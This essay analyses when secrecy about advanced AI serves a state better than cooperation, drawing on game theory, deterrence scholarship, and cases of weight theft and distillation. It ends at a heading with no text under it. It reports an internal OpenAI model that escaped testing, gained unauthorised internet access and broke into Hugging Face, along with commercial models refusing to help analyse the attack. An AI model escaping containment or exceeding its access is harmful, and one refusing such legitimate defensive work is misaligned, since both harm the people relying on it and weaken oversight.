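# When secrecy about AI development serves a state better than cooperation

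## What does it mean for a state to be secret or cooperative about AI?

Secrecy about AI development means withholding information about advanced AI systems from a rival state, an ally or the public. Cooperation means any agreed exchange or restraint between states, from a warning about a newly found danger to a joint limit on how capable the systems may become. A state that leads in AI has reasons for both. The technology has military and commercial value, so the state can lose its lead by sharing it. But an accident with a powerful system could harm countries that had no part in building it, and no state can prevent every such accident alone.

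Most of the debate concerns frontier AI, the most capable models at a given time, whether or not their developers have released them. A model consists largely of its weights, the numbers that a computer adjusts during training. Anyone with a copy of the weights and enough hardware can run the model. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights to itself and sells access over the internet, while the developer of an open-weight model lets anyone download them. The word "open" can mislead. The economist Daniel Björkegren points out in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2026) that laboratories that release weights usually keep back the training data and the code.

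In the United States, private companies build the frontier models, so most of the secrets the government might want to guard began as company secrets. When OpenAI was founded in 2015, it promised to encourage its researchers to publish, and it released the code and weights of its first language model, GPT-1. It released GPT-2 in stages, out of concern that people might use such models for influence campaigns. From GPT-3 onwards, OpenAI and much of the industry kept their weights and training procedures secret. Björkegren adds that some observers noticed the secrecy began at about the time the models became commercially valuable. A government that treats these secrets as a national asset is therefore taking over arrangements that companies made partly for profit. Its interests can conflict with a company's, for instance when the company wants to sell to foreign customers whom the government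 would rather refuse.

### What a state can hide, and from whom

A state can be open or closed about each of these separately:

- Weights. Someone who steals them has the finished model and skips the cost of training it.
- Training methods, meaning the algorithms, data and engineering practice behind a model. A rival that learns them still has to buy the computing power and do the training, but with fewer false starts.
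- Capability levels, or what the best models can do, including the unreleased ones. Nobody can build a model from this knowledge alone. A rival can use it to judge how far behind it is.
- Discovered hazards. These are dangers that researchers find in a model, or flaws in other technology that a model helps them find.
- Safety techniques, the methods for keeping a model under its operators' control and for stopping people from misusing it.
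- Intentions: what a state plans to build, how soon, and what would make it stop.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom uses a similar list in *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, with separate entries for source code and basic science. A contributor to the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit concerned with the risks of powerful technologies, sorts such items into technical information (papers, data, source code) and strategic information (goals, forecasts, the membership of ethics boards), and argues that openness can't be measured on a single scale. For example, a developer can publish its goals and still keep its code secret.

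Who gets access is a separate choice, and information can spread beyond the intended audience. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its Llama model only to approved researchers and officials. A week later they were on the open internet, where anyone, including Meta's rivals, could download them. The Manhattan Project, which built the first atomic bombs, kept its work from the American public, yet key information still reached the Soviet Union (Katzke and Futerman, 2024). Their paper, *The Manhattan Trap*, is about a possible race to artificial superintelligence, an AI system that vastly exceeds human performance at nearly all cognitive tasks. They also worry that a government in such a race would have to build the system quickly and in secret, without public input, and so would weaken its own claim to be defending democracy.

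A state can decide separately which details of a discovery to publish, share with allies or keep secret, as events in early December 2026 show. Researchers at the American AI companies Anthropic and OpenAI were testing unreleased models when they separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They told the US government. On December 2 the White House cyber office (ONCD), the National Security Agency (NSA) and the civilian cybersecurity agency (CISA) announced that American companies had disclosed discoveries affecting some cryptography now in use, but did not name the algorithms. The next day Ollie Whitehouse, chief technology officer of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, told journalists that his agency had learned of the discovery from its American partner through classified channels. According to Martin (2026), in *UK cyber agency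 confirms new encryption threat, separate from Anthropic research*, Whitehouse called the discovery new and valid, but declined to identify the algorithms or say whether the threat involved quantum computers.

On December 5, Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) confirmed in a joint statement that the weaknesses exist. They said that the newer US post-quantum standards, which use different mathematics, do not have these weaknesses, and that both companies will move their own systems to those standards by the first half of 2027. They are withholding their methods and the exact dates of discovery, and have restricted access to the findings.

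The United States and its companies told everyone that the hazard existed and how to remedy it, but kept the method secret. Britain evidently knew more than the public did, since Whitehouse could vouch for the discovery and say that it was unrelated to a separate paper Anthropic had published that Monday. Rival governments could read the public warning and start repairing their own networks. But the warning also revealed to any laboratory with a strong model that there is something to find, and the reassurance about the post-quantum standards narrows the search.

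### Forms of cooperation

The least demanding form of cooperation is a warning, such as the one the NSA passed to Britain. The sender decides what to include and has no further obligations. A state can also warn a rival, or the whole world.

Joint testing, in which two governments or their laboratories examine a model together or compare results from the same tests, is a more demanding form of cooperation. A good test can itself be sensitive. To find out whether a model could help someone make a biological or nuclear weapon, the testers need to know a good deal about making one. *In Which Areas of Technical AI Safety Could Geopolitical Rivals Cooperate?* (2025) cites this as a case where national-security information could leak to the partner. The paper notes that Americans and Chinese already work together on AI research, and it weighs the risks separately for four areas of safety work because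 a partner may learn much more from one kind of project than from another.

Under common safety standards, each state agrees to hold its own developers to the same rules, such as what they must test before a release. The states do not have to reveal much to each other, but they give up some freedom. Without inspections, each also has to trust that the other is enforcing the rules.

With verified limits, states don't have to rely on each other's promises. They might cap the computing power used in a training run, or ban a class of system outright, and let inspectors or monitoring equipment check compliance. Katzke and Futerman list compute controls and verification regimes among the proposals for avoiding a superintelligence race, and note that some people would go as far as a global moratorium. But an inspection thorough enough to prove compliance may also expose military or technical secrets.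 Arms-control negotiators know this problem well, as the transparency–security trade-off.

Joint development, in which several states build one system together, is the most demanding form of cooperation because the partners have to share methods and, in some form, control over the weights. The partners can still keep the project highly secret from everyone else. The plan that Katzke and Futerman criticise is partly cooperative, since a coalition of democracies would pool its efforts to reach superintelligence before China. A state can cooperate closely with its allies as a way of racing against its rivals, so a single scale from "secret" to "cooperative" cannot describe its policy.

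### Racing and restraint as a game

A state dealing with an ally mainly has to decide how much to share, but rivals must also make choices without being sure what the other will do. Theorists study such choices with simple games. Suppose that two states, A and B, can each hold back from building the most dangerous AI systems or race to build them. Each outcome is given a number for each state, with higher numbers for outcomes that are better for that state. A pair of choices is a Nash equilibrium if neither state could do better by changing only its own choice.

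In the prisoner's dilemma, each state would most like to race while the other holds back. The first number in each cell is A's payoff and the second is B's.

| Prisoner's dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 3, 3 | 0, 4 |
| A races | 4, 0 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 4 by racing and 3 by holding back. If B races, A gets 2 by racing and 0 by holding back. Racing is better for A either way, and the same is true for B, so the only equilibrium is for both to race and get 2, although both would prefer the 3 they would get by holding back. Cooperation is more likely when the same players meet repeatedly. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* describes how Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher, who devised the game, persuaded two colleagues to play it a hundred times in a row in 1950. The two often cooperated. A player who cheats in one round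 can expect retaliation in the next, but that threat doesn't deter two states that believe a single race will settle everything.

Swap the 3 and the 4 and the game becomes a trust dilemma, also known as a stag hunt.

| Trust dilemma | B holds back | B races |
|---|---|---|
| A holds back | 4, 4 | 0, 3 |
| A races | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

If two states each like joint restraint best but would rather race than hold back alone, there are two equilibria, one in which both hold back and one in which both race. Which one they reach depends on what each expects the other to do.

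How confident must A be? Let *p* be the probability, in A's judgment, that B will hold back. If A holds back, it gets 4 with probability *p* and 0 otherwise, so on average it gets 4*p*. If A races, it gets 3 with probability *p* and 2 otherwise:

3*p* + 2(1 − *p*) = 2 + *p*

Restraint has the higher expected payoff when 4*p* is greater than 2 + *p*, or when *p* is greater than 2/3. If A has no idea what B will do and sets *p* at 1/2, its expected payoff is 2 from restraint and 2.5 from racing. A therefore races, even though joint restraint is the outcome it wants most.

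The two-thirds threshold depends on these particular payoffs. Katzke and Futerman use 10 for joint restraint, 2 for racing alone, 1 for a mutual race and 0 for restraint alone (if their table is read in the order that fits their own definition), and the same calculation gives a threshold of one-ninth. They are describing a race so dangerous that a state should hold back even if it thinks its rival will probably cheat.

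*Cooperation under the security dilemma* (Jervis, 1978) argues that cooperation is more likely when being exploited does little harm, exploiting the other side brings little gain, mutual cooperation brings a large gain, mutual failure to cooperate does great harm, and each side expects the other to cooperate. Jervis was working with the prisoner's dilemma, but the payoff conditions also apply to the trust dilemma above. There, changing any one of the four payoffs by one point in the direction that favours cooperation lowers the threshold from two-thirds to one-half. An agreement that reduces the harm from being cheated can therefore encourage cooperation as much as one that makes cheating less attractive.

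A state may build a technology it knows is dangerous if it fears that a rival will build it otherwise. Katzke and Futerman imagine an American government that sees a 10 percent chance of losing control of a superintelligence if it builds one, and a 20 percent chance that China will build one if America does not. If the government considers a Chinese superintelligence as bad as losing control of its own, it would build the system. An agreement that lowered the chance of China building one to below 10 percent would reverse the decision, even if everyone still thought the technology was just as dangerous.

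People who argue about an AI race often disagree about which of the two tables applies. Those who expect the winner to keep its system under control and gain lasting power from it will give the 4 to the state that races alone, while those who expect a race to end in war or loss of control will give it to joint restraint. In the second case, secrecy matters because it affects *p*. The more A hides, the more B has to guess about A's restraint, so a policy that protects A's lead may also push *p* below B's threshold.

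This is close to the security dilemma, in which steps that one state takes for its own safety make another less safe. According to Jervis, the dilemma eases when defence has the advantage over attack and when a defensive posture looks different from an offensive one. The cryptographic discoveries do not meet the second condition, because a government that knows of a weakness can repair its own networks and can also try to read the messages of a state that has not repaired its own. A foreign government cannot tell from the public statements which of these Washington intends.

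### Who leads in December 2026

Private American companies lead, with closed models. In *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, the machine-learning researcher Sebastian Raschka (2026) measured the gap in days by finding when a public closed model first reached a given open-weight model's score. On December 3, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 had the top score, 368. The best open-weight model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, scored 337, which a closed model had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon Ergo, was 177 days behind. The comparison covers only publicly available models. Anthropic and OpenAI made their cryptographic discoveries with unreleased models, so the public scores understate what the leading laboratories have, by an amount that outsiders cannot measure. China leads in the spread of open-weight models. Chinese models made up 41 percent of downloads over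 the past year on Hugging Face, the main site for sharing them, according to Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory*. The US government increasingly decides who may use the strongest American models, as Constantin (2026) reported in July in *The White House is now deciding who gets access*, though the White House calls the companies' participation voluntary.

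## What is the strategic case for keeping advanced AI secret?

A leading state can argue that secrecy may keep it ahead, stop rivals from preparing countermeasures, avoid alarming them into racing faster, strengthen its bargaining position, and keep dangerous tools away from criminals and terrorists. Some of these arguments justify hiding a model's weights but give little reason to hide what the model can do.

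### Preserving a lead

Copying an algorithm takes almost no effort, so if the leading state publishes its methods, rivals can catch up without repeating the research. A leader with rivals close behind cannot slow down without losing its lead. If both claims are true, a leader that wants more time should keep its methods secret. It could use that time to make its systems safer or to gain power over other states.

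Bostrom's main concern (technical report 2016, journal article 2017) is safety. He gives the example of a method for controlling an AI that takes six months to design, build and test once the rest of the system works. A developer a year ahead of its rivals can do that work and still finish first, but one that is only a month ahead must skip it or give up the lead, possibly to someone less careful. The same problem arises if a safe AI runs a hundred times slower than an unsafe one. Openness also adds competitors, which makes it more likely that at least one will go ahead without safeguards.

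A toy model in Bostrom's notes shows why closed development favours large projects. Suppose an AI requires one or more separate ideas, and a lone researcher has a 10 percent chance of finding each one in the time available. Ten researchers who share their work have a chance of 1 − 0.9¹⁰, or about 65 percent, for each idea. If the AI needs only one idea, the group is 6.5 times as likely to succeed. If it needs five, the group is nearly 12,000 times as likely (6.5⁵). But if everyone publishes, the lone researcher can use the first four ideas once they are found, and the group's advantage on the last is again only 6.5 to 1. Bostrom calls the model too simple to be realistic, but it suggests that a big national programme has more to gain from secrecy than a small laboratory does.

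None of this helps safety unless the leader spends its time on safety, and it may prefer to extend its lead. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports that, of 20 participants who clearly addressed the question, half expected laboratories to keep models capable of AI research in-house, and only a fifth expected a public release. One advantage they saw in keeping such a model private was faster research for its developer.

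The main objection to secrecy is that it shuts out people who could find mistakes. Bostrom thinks developers can fool themselves about a system's safety more easily than about its abilities, because they get more objective feedback on its abilities. Outsiders might therefore help safety more than performance. Secrecy may also slow the science, since researchers in different organisations repeat each other's work and talented people prefer employers who let them publish. For these reasons, Bostrom judges each kind of openness separately.

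| What a developer shares | Bostrom's judgment | His reason |
|---|---|---|
| Safety techniques and risk analysis | Good | Outsiders can contribute, provided the material doesn't give away much else |
| Goals, values and governance | Generally good | Competitors who expect to gain from a project's success have less reason to cut corners |
| Capabilities and forecasts | Mixed | Society can prepare and governments can intervene, but rivals may race harder |
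| Science and source code | Risky late in a race | Rivals draw level, and the leader can no longer afford to pause |
| Data | Much like source code | Some data sets raise privacy problems, and many suit only one application |

A project could publish its science and code at first and become secretive later, because anything published many years before the decisive stage would probably have spread by then anyway. But if the project keeps the option of secrecy, its openness isn't a credible promise to share the benefits of advanced AI.

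Bostrom asks what would be best for the world, which may differ from what is best for the leader. To use his argument, a state has to show that it would be more careful than its rivals. He warns that most groups will think they are exceptionally altruistic and safety-minded, whether or not they are.

### Denying rivals a countermeasure

A state has a reason to hide a capability that a rival could counter once it knew about it. A tank still works after the enemy learns of it, but some weapons depend on a weakness that the enemy could repair. The political scientists Green and Long (2017) call these clandestine capabilities in *Invisible Doomsday Machines*. In the 1960s, for example, the United States was very good at tracking Soviet ballistic missile submarines, and it kept this secret for fear that the Soviets would make the submarines quieter. A spy ring then told Moscow, and the Americans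 needed years to recover part of the ability.

However, a secret weapon can't deter a rival that doesn't know about it. Mahnken (2020), in *Selective Disclosure*, quotes President Reagan's science adviser, George Keyworth: "There's no deterrence in a black program." The Soviet Union built Perimetr, a system meant to guarantee nuclear retaliation, and kept it secret for some time. A rival that underestimates a state's hidden strength may start a war it would otherwise have avoided. The state could announce the weapon, but the rival may not believe it, and a demonstration may show the rival which weaknesses to fix.

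Green and Long propose two tests for deciding whether to reveal a capability: whether the owner could replace it, and how easily the adversary could counter it. According to East German intelligence sources, the United States developed an electronic warfare programme, CANOPY WING, in the early 1980s to disrupt Soviet command systems. It would have been hard to replace, and the Soviets could probably have fixed the weaknesses cheaply, so the United States had good reason to hide it. In 1983, by contrast, after Soviet forces shot down a Korean airliner, the Reagan administration released intercepts of Soviet air defence communications to expose Moscow's false account. The interception method was useful but not unique, and the Soviet air defence forces were likely to resist a costly overhaul of their procedures.

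Earlier scholars mostly held that states have little reason to reveal such capabilities. Green and Long (2020), in *Conceal or Reveal?*, argue that a long peacetime competition can change this, because a state may gain more from impressing its rival for years than it would lose from the disclosure in a war that may never come. A state can also reveal what a weapon does while hiding how it works. In the 1980s, the United States apparently let the Soviets learn that stealth aircraft were effective while feeding them false technical details. In 1988, the CIA still had no evidence of a Soviet system to counter stealth aircraft.

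The first example is an attack on computer software. Both tests favour secrecy if the attack exploits a flaw that is the only way into an important network and that the network's owner could patch in a day. If the attacker has many similar flaws in reserve, it loses little by revealing one, even though that one will stop working.

The cryptographic weaknesses of December 2026 are harder to classify. A weakness in widely used mathematics would be hard to replace, which favours secrecy. Governments and companies can respond by adopting the existing post-quantum standards, but this is slow, which favours disclosure on Green and Long's second test. Anthropic and OpenAI had expected their own migration to take several more years before they brought it forward. Two considerations outside the tests probably mattered more. American networks use the same cryptography as everyone else's, so the United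 States could not protect itself quietly. And two laboratories had found weaknesses separately, so a foreign one might do the same. The companies consulted the government closely on what to disclose and when. As with the stealth aircraft, people could learn of the effect but not the mechanism. The partial disclosure caused some alarm, with a week of conflicting warnings that rattled markets, according to *The world is not ending* (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay, 2026).

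A general-purpose model is more like the tank. It can still do advanced mathematics or write good software after a rival learns that it can, and no patch removes such broad abilities. The rival can build its own model or strengthen its defences, but both take time, and it already has reason to do both. The owner can also train a replacement. Both tests therefore favour revealing what the model can do, especially if the owner has a better one on the way. Mahnken says a state should consider how easily it can take the next step before it reveals the last one. This case for revealing abilities does not extend to publishing the weights, which gives the rival the model itself. The need to prevent countermeasures is therefore a good reason to hide particular attacks that a model discovers, but not its general level of ability.

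Too much secrecy can also make a capability less useful to its owner. In the 1860s the French army developed an early machine gun, the mitrailleuse, so secretly that it had little chance to learn how to use it, and the gun made little difference in the Franco-Prussian War. Holmes (2020) argues in *Article Review 145*, a review of Green and Long's article, that a weapon nobody practises with tends to disappoint. In American war games, even classified ones, many players lack clearance for the most secret programmes. One wargamer told Green and Long that such capabilities appear as "magic pixie dust", which players must trust to work. An official who knows only that a secret AI model exists would have the same difficulty planning around it.

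### Avoiding a faster race

A rival decides how much to spend on AI partly by looking at what others have built. If it sees a large advance, it may spend more and test less, so a leader might slow the race by hiding the advance. China long hid new weapons to forestall a concerted response, a strategy called "hide and bide", but by 2015 it was displaying anti-ship missiles in a parade. Mahnken treats concealment as a way to delay a rival's reaction, because a competitor that thinks a weapon is years away has no urgent reason to prepare for it.

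Secrecy can keep a rival from racing only if the rival takes silence as a sign that little is happening, and would be likely to respond to news of the state's progress by racing rather than giving up or proposing a deal. Bostrom notes that in one simple model of an AI race, openness about capabilities makes the race more dangerous even when it reveals nothing about how to build an AI. This result depends on the model's assumptions, which need closer examination.

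The objection to secrecy is that a closed programme can look more threatening than it is, because a rival that can't see the results may assume the worst. After the December announcements, for instance, foreign governments will wonder what else unreleased American models have found. Mahnken observes that a state known for hiding weapons and then unveiling them can acquire a reputation for having more in reserve. He considers this useful because it makes an adversary cautious, but a cautious adversary may also arm. Fear of a hidden programme can even provoke an attack. *Known Unknowns* (Debs and Monteiro, 2013) shows that a state may strike without conclusive evidence that its rival is arming.

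Private laboratories are poorly suited to hiding their AI capabilities. Participants in *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* mentioned insiders who leak milestones, a culture of boasting about capabilities, and economic pressure to sell them. A government that wanted rivals to underestimate American AI would have to persuade companies to stop publicizing what their systems can do.

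### Bargaining under uncertainty

A state's bargaining position depends partly on what its opponent thinks would happen in a fight. An opponent that can't measure the state's strength may offer more, or leave the state alone, to be safe. The state then gets some of the benefit of strength without having to build all of it, which gives it a reason to hide weakness as well as strength.

*Strategic Uncertainty as a Cause of War* (Meirowitz and Sartori, 2008) models two states that start with no secrets, invest in military capacity and then bargain. If the talks fail, they fight, and the outcome depends on their capacities. In a large class of such models, each state has an incentive to keep the other uncertain about how much it has invested, even though this creates a risk of war.

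Suppose state B cannot observe state A's weapons purchases but can predict them exactly. B offers A just enough to prevent a war. Since no war will come, A can save money by secretly buying fewer weapons. But B can foresee this and will offer less, which gives A a reason to arm. No single predictable level of arms is stable, so the states keep each other uncertain, and sometimes one misjudges the other and they fight.

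*Strategic Ambiguity and Arms Proliferation* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2008) models a big power with advanced weapons facing a small power that may be trying to acquire them. The small power can admit inspectors, who never make mistakes, or refuse them. The big power may be a dove that never wants to attack, a hawk that always does, or an opportunist that attacks only if it thinks the small power is unarmed or probably unarmed.

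In a simplified version, let *a* be what an opportunist gains by attacking an unarmed opponent, *c* the extra cost if the opponent turns out to be armed, and *d* the harm it expects from leaving an armed opponent alone. If it thinks the opponent is armed with probability *q*, an attack brings *a* − *qc* on average and restraint brings −*qd*. It therefore attacks when

*a* > *q*(*c* − *d*)

With *a* = 4, *c* = 10 and *d* = 2, it attacks if *q* is less than one half. An inspection that finds no weapons sets *q* at zero, which leads to an attack. A small power that expects inspections therefore has a strong incentive to arm beforehand, while one that can refuse them may be protected enough by doubt alone. Baliga and Sjöström find that for some values, ambiguity reduces the spread of weapons and leaves both countries better off.

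A small power that has weapons may also want ambiguity. If it reveals them, the big power may think it would pass them to terrorists, and attack. Israel has never said whether it has nuclear weapons, possibly to get some deterrence without provoking sanctions or an arms race.

Under ambiguity, the big power sometimes attacks an armed opponent it would have left alone if it had known about the weapons. These mistakes can hurt the small power so much that it would rather disclose everything, even where the big power prefers ambiguity. Ambiguity can also fail to protect an unarmed country, as it did when the United States invaded Iraq in 2003. Saddam Hussein had told his inner circle that Iraq had no weapons of mass destruction, but he refused to remove other countries' doubt because he thought the truth would embolden his enemies.

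Ambiguity can also help a country that faces two kinds of enemy. *Strategic ambiguity about military capacity with multiple adversaries* models a country with one adversary that would attack if the country were weak and another that would strike first if the country were growing stronger. Whether ambiguity helps depends on how hawkish the adversaries are and how accurate their intelligence is.

The case for ambiguity about AI capabilities is stronger for a country that is behind than for the leader. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, everyone already knows that the big power is strong, and only the small power's arsenal is in doubt. They cite an earlier model in which weak countries gain from ambiguity, while strong countries dislike it because it keeps them from exploiting weak ones. The United States has the best public models, so it gains little by making China guess whether it is ahead.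 China might gain more by keeping others uncertain about how capable its unreleased models are. The United States might too, if its government believed its lead was smaller than China thought.

### Keeping dangerous tools from third parties

States also worry about people who would use AI for crime or terrorism. If such people can't build a capable model or get an equivalent elsewhere, a developer can deny them the capability by keeping the weights private. A leading state and its rival could both accept this argument because it doesn't depend on hostility between states.

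Whether keeping a model secret works depends on who can get similar capabilities another way. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* (Commey, 2026) compares sophisticated attackers, opportunistic attackers and the many scattered defenders who maintain software and networks. An intelligence agency or organised criminal group may steal the weights, train a copy on the model's answers, buy access through an intermediary or use a foreign model. The maintainer of a small software project often can't do any of these. If sophisticated attackers find substitutes faster than defenders do, secrecy gives the attackers a head start.

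Commey assumes that each group has a constant rate λ of finding a substitute for an unreleased AI model, so the chance that it still lacks one after *t* years is e^(−λ*t*). His baseline rates are 0.95 a year for sophisticated attackers and 0.70 for defenders. After one year, the attackers still lack a substitute with probability 0.39 and the defenders with probability 0.50. If the AI model is equally useful to both, releasing it therefore adds more to the defenders' expected capability. But an opportunist with no other route has a rate near zero and gets almost the full benefit of a release. Under Commey's assumptions, secrecy is therefore less effective against the sophisticated adversaries a security agency usually fears most than against amateurs.

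These rates are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. When Commey varied 13 inputs, each of his four policies, from controlled access to weights with minimal restrictions, came out best under some combination. He also examines a compromise in which selected defenders get the model first and the public gets it later. The defenders gain an exclusive head start only if they put protections in place before the attackers find a substitute and before the public release. Suppose the defenders take six months on average (with a constant rate of two a year), the attackers' rate is 0.95, and the public release comes after six months. The probability of success is then

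2 / (2 + 0.95) × (1 − e^(−2.95 × 0.5)) ≈ 0.52

or little better than even. The defenders can improve it by working faster, which may matter more than the length of the window.

In July 2026 Hugging Face, the model-sharing site, had to analyse more than 17,000 recorded actions of an AI agent that had broken into its systems. It first tried commercial models, which refused because the evidence contained real attack commands. The company finished the work with an open-weight model, GLM 5.2, on its own computers. The case shows that restrictions aimed at attackers can delay a defender during an attack, though it does not show that open weights are safer overall.

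The case for secrecy can fail entirely if a foreign developer releases a comparable model. Commey notes that American chip controls may slow the training of new Chinese models but can't stop a Chinese laboratory from publishing one it has already trained. Secrecy is therefore most useful for capabilities that no available model has. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) describes a possible policy along these lines, in which the United States encourages open weights up to some level of capability and protects the most advanced models as national security assets.

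### The costs of secrecy at home

A government or company that hides information from rivals usually hides it from the public too. According to *Internal Deployment Gaps in AI Regulation* (2026), governments and the public generally know little about how AI companies use models internally, including for AI research. When a public product has a problem, customers complain and the developer often fixes it, but nobody outside the company sees problems with an internal model. *AI Behind Closed Doors* (2025) suggests that companies may run internal systems with fewer safety constraints and less testing than released ones, though it calls this speculative for lack of outside evidence.

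OpenAI's investigation of the Hugging Face break-in found that the main driver was an internal-only OpenAI research model being tested with reduced safeguards. The model gained unauthorised access to the internet and broke into another company's systems. Commey points out that releasing the weights publicly might not have prevented this. But outsiders had no chance to examine the model, and the incident undermines the assumption that a model is safe as long as it stays in the laboratory.

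Secrecy also makes it hard to tell a security measure from a commercial one. *Brokerage in the Black Box* (2026) argues that AI remains opaque partly because opacity helps developers move quickly and compete, and that people increasingly treat disclosure of weights or training data as a security vulnerability. A company that sells controlled access profits whether or not the control protects anyone. Commey concludes that a laboratory's preference is a poor guide to what is best for society, and he applies this equally to companies that profit from openness.

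James Marks, a retired American major general who once commanded the Army Intelligence Center, argues in *There's a strategic risk hidden inside closed AI systems* (2026) that no commander would accept a weapon or communications network that depended on a single supplier. The supplier of a closed model can change it or cut off access overnight, whereas armed forces can inspect an open-weight model, adapt it and run it on their own computers. Marks adds that restricted access weakens defenders, who need strong models to find flaws in their own systems, and that other countries will release open models whatever the United States does.

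The warning about dependence is convincing, but a government could avoid most of that dependence by obtaining the weights under contract and running the model itself, without making them public. Marks says less about the opportunist who can't get a comparable model elsewhere. His argument is strongest for models that rivals have already matched, because an American company that keeps such a model secret denies China little and may leave the American armed forces unable to inspect what they use.

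## How long can a lead in AI be kept secret?

Keeping a model secret helps a state only until its rival has something as good. The rival can steal the model, hire people who built it, train on its public answers or do the research itself. In Commey's model of withholding, each route has a yearly rate at which the rival catches up, and the rates add up if the routes are independent. In an invented example, the rate is 1.0 for the rival's own research, 0.6 for learning from the model's answers and 0.4 for theft. The total is 2.0, so the rival needs six months on average. Making theft impossible would cut the total to 1.6 and raise the average to seven and a half months, a gain of only six weeks. If the leader also stopped the rival from learning from the answers, the average would be a year. Real routes are not independent, because a stolen method also speeds up the rival's own research, but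 the example shows why guarding a single route may gain a leader little.

### Theft of weights

A developer may not notice that a thief has copied a model's weights, because the developer still has the originals. But the thief needs hardware to run them. The Chinese company Moonshot AI recommends at least 64 accelerators (specialised AI chips) for its Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion weights. That much hardware is out of reach for most criminals, though not for a government. A stolen model also goes out of date, and the thief learns little from it about how to train the next one.

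The break-in at Hugging Face was not the only failure of its kind. *Internal Models Escape OpenAI and Anthropic* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that models from both laboratories escaped internal testing and hacked other companies. This is only indirect evidence about theft, since containing a model is a different task from stopping a thief, but both require a company to control what leaves its network.

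Simulations suggest that states would at least try to steal AI secrets. In Intelligence Rising, a tabletop exercise, players act as governments and AI companies racing to build radically transformative AI. *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues, 2024) draws lessons from 43 games played between September 2020 and July 2024. Theft of model weights or secret algorithms was among the most common events, and several teams often built radically transformative AI at the same time.

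The evidence is what three senior facilitators recalled when an outside specialist questioned them. The designers made the game partly to raise awareness of catastrophic risks from AI, and in any such game the rules and the facilitators determine how easily a theft succeeds. Players can also order a theft without the risk of prison that a real spy faces. The games are therefore reasonable evidence that people in these roles readily think of theft, but they are a poor guide to how often it would work.

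### Movement of people

A laboratory's documents do not contain everything its staff know. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance*, a study of what atomic spying might teach AI policymakers, discusses tacit knowledge, or skills that people cannot easily write down. One example is research taste, a sense of which problems are worth pursuing. The AI researcher Andrej Karpathy has described how doctoral students acquire it partly by watching an adviser's face while they pitch an idea. A rival cannot acquire research taste by copying files, but it can hire someone who has it.

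A state can vet researchers and restrict what they see, but those who leave take their knowledge with them. Private companies have nothing like the government's system of security clearances. Heavy-handed measures can also backfire. During the Cold War the United States deported Qian Xuesen, a Chinese-born aerospace engineer, over unproven allegations that he was a spy, and he went on to build missile systems for China.

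How much a leaked idea helps a rival depends on what the rival lacks. The scaling hypothesis holds that current techniques are enough to produce transformative AI if developers make the models large enough. If this is right, a rival that is behind mainly lacks hardware and the will to spend, so an abstract idea about algorithms helps it less. Engineering details would still help, because even supporters of the hypothesis say that reproducing a large model takes a great deal of adjustment.

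### Learning from a model's answers

A company that sells access to a closed model also gives customers material they can use to imitate the model. In distillation, a developer sends a strong model many questions and uses the answers to train another model. Developers use this technique legitimately, but American laboratories object when competitors use false accounts to distill their models.

On September 8, 2026, the NSA, the FBI and CISA accused six Chinese companies (DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai) of distilling AI models on an industrial scale. According to eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026), the agencies traced the campaigns to at least late 2024 and thought the Chinese government was probably aware of them. The companies allegedly spread their requests across many accounts, cloud providers and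 grey-market resellers. China's Ministry of Commerce replied that the accusations lacked factual and legal grounds. Anthropic had reported in February that three of the six companies held more than 16 million exchanges with its Claude models through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts.

Sources disagree about how much distillation helps the copiers. CyberScoop reported that the American agencies called it the core of the companies' strategy. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* argues that the most valuable ability to copy is step-by-step reasoning, which is also the most expensive to build. But Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* notes that MiniMax accounted for over 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot for over 3.4 million, while DeepSeek's share was too small to make much difference to its next model.

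Distillation probably shortens the leader's advantage without removing it. Drawing on experience at Zyphra, an AI company that uses distillation, Beren writes in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be* (2026) that training on another model's answers mostly gives a model a start. He says the large gains come later from reinforcement learning, in which the model practises on problems whose answers a computer can check. That requires computing power, which Chinese companies are short of. In 2025, Anthropic spent over ten times as much on computing power as MiniMax and Zhipu (the company behind Z.ai) combined, according to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026). Even Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, who accused China of industrial-scale distillation in April, said that the copies do not match the full capabilities of the originals, according to the Washington Examiner's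 *China is conducting industrial-scale espionage to steal US AI technology* (2026).

A developer can hide a model's reasoning, verify its customers and alter the model's answers when it suspects copying. These measures can fail too. A committee of the US House of Representatives found that Chinese users kept their access through proxies and resellers after American laboratories tightened their controls, according to ASIS International's *Distillation AI Systems*. Distilling a model requires getting answers from it, so keeping the model entirely in-house would prevent this kind of copying, but the developer would lose the revenue that helps pay for its next model.

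### Rediscovery and the news that something works

A rival with good scientists will find many of the leader's ideas without help. Secrecy can force the rival to run its own failed experiments, but it cannot prevent the discovery. DeepSeek released its reasoning model R1 in January 2025, a few months after OpenAI's o1. OpenAI had kept o1's method secret, yet R1 rivalled o1 at about a thirtieth of the cost, according to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*. It's hard to tell how much DeepSeek rediscovered on its own, since the American agencies date its distillation to the same period.

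Merely learning that something works also saves a rival effort, because it can then concentrate on a line of research it knows will succeed. A leader can keep this secret only until it sells, demonstrates or warns about the capability, as the US government did with the cryptographic weaknesses in December 2026.

A security fix can reveal the flaw it repairs. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model from Z.ai, could turn security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the updates. The fixes were already public, so anyone could compare them with the old code to work out what had been wrong. Each attack cost roughly $1,000 to develop.

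### What atomic spies gave the Soviet Union

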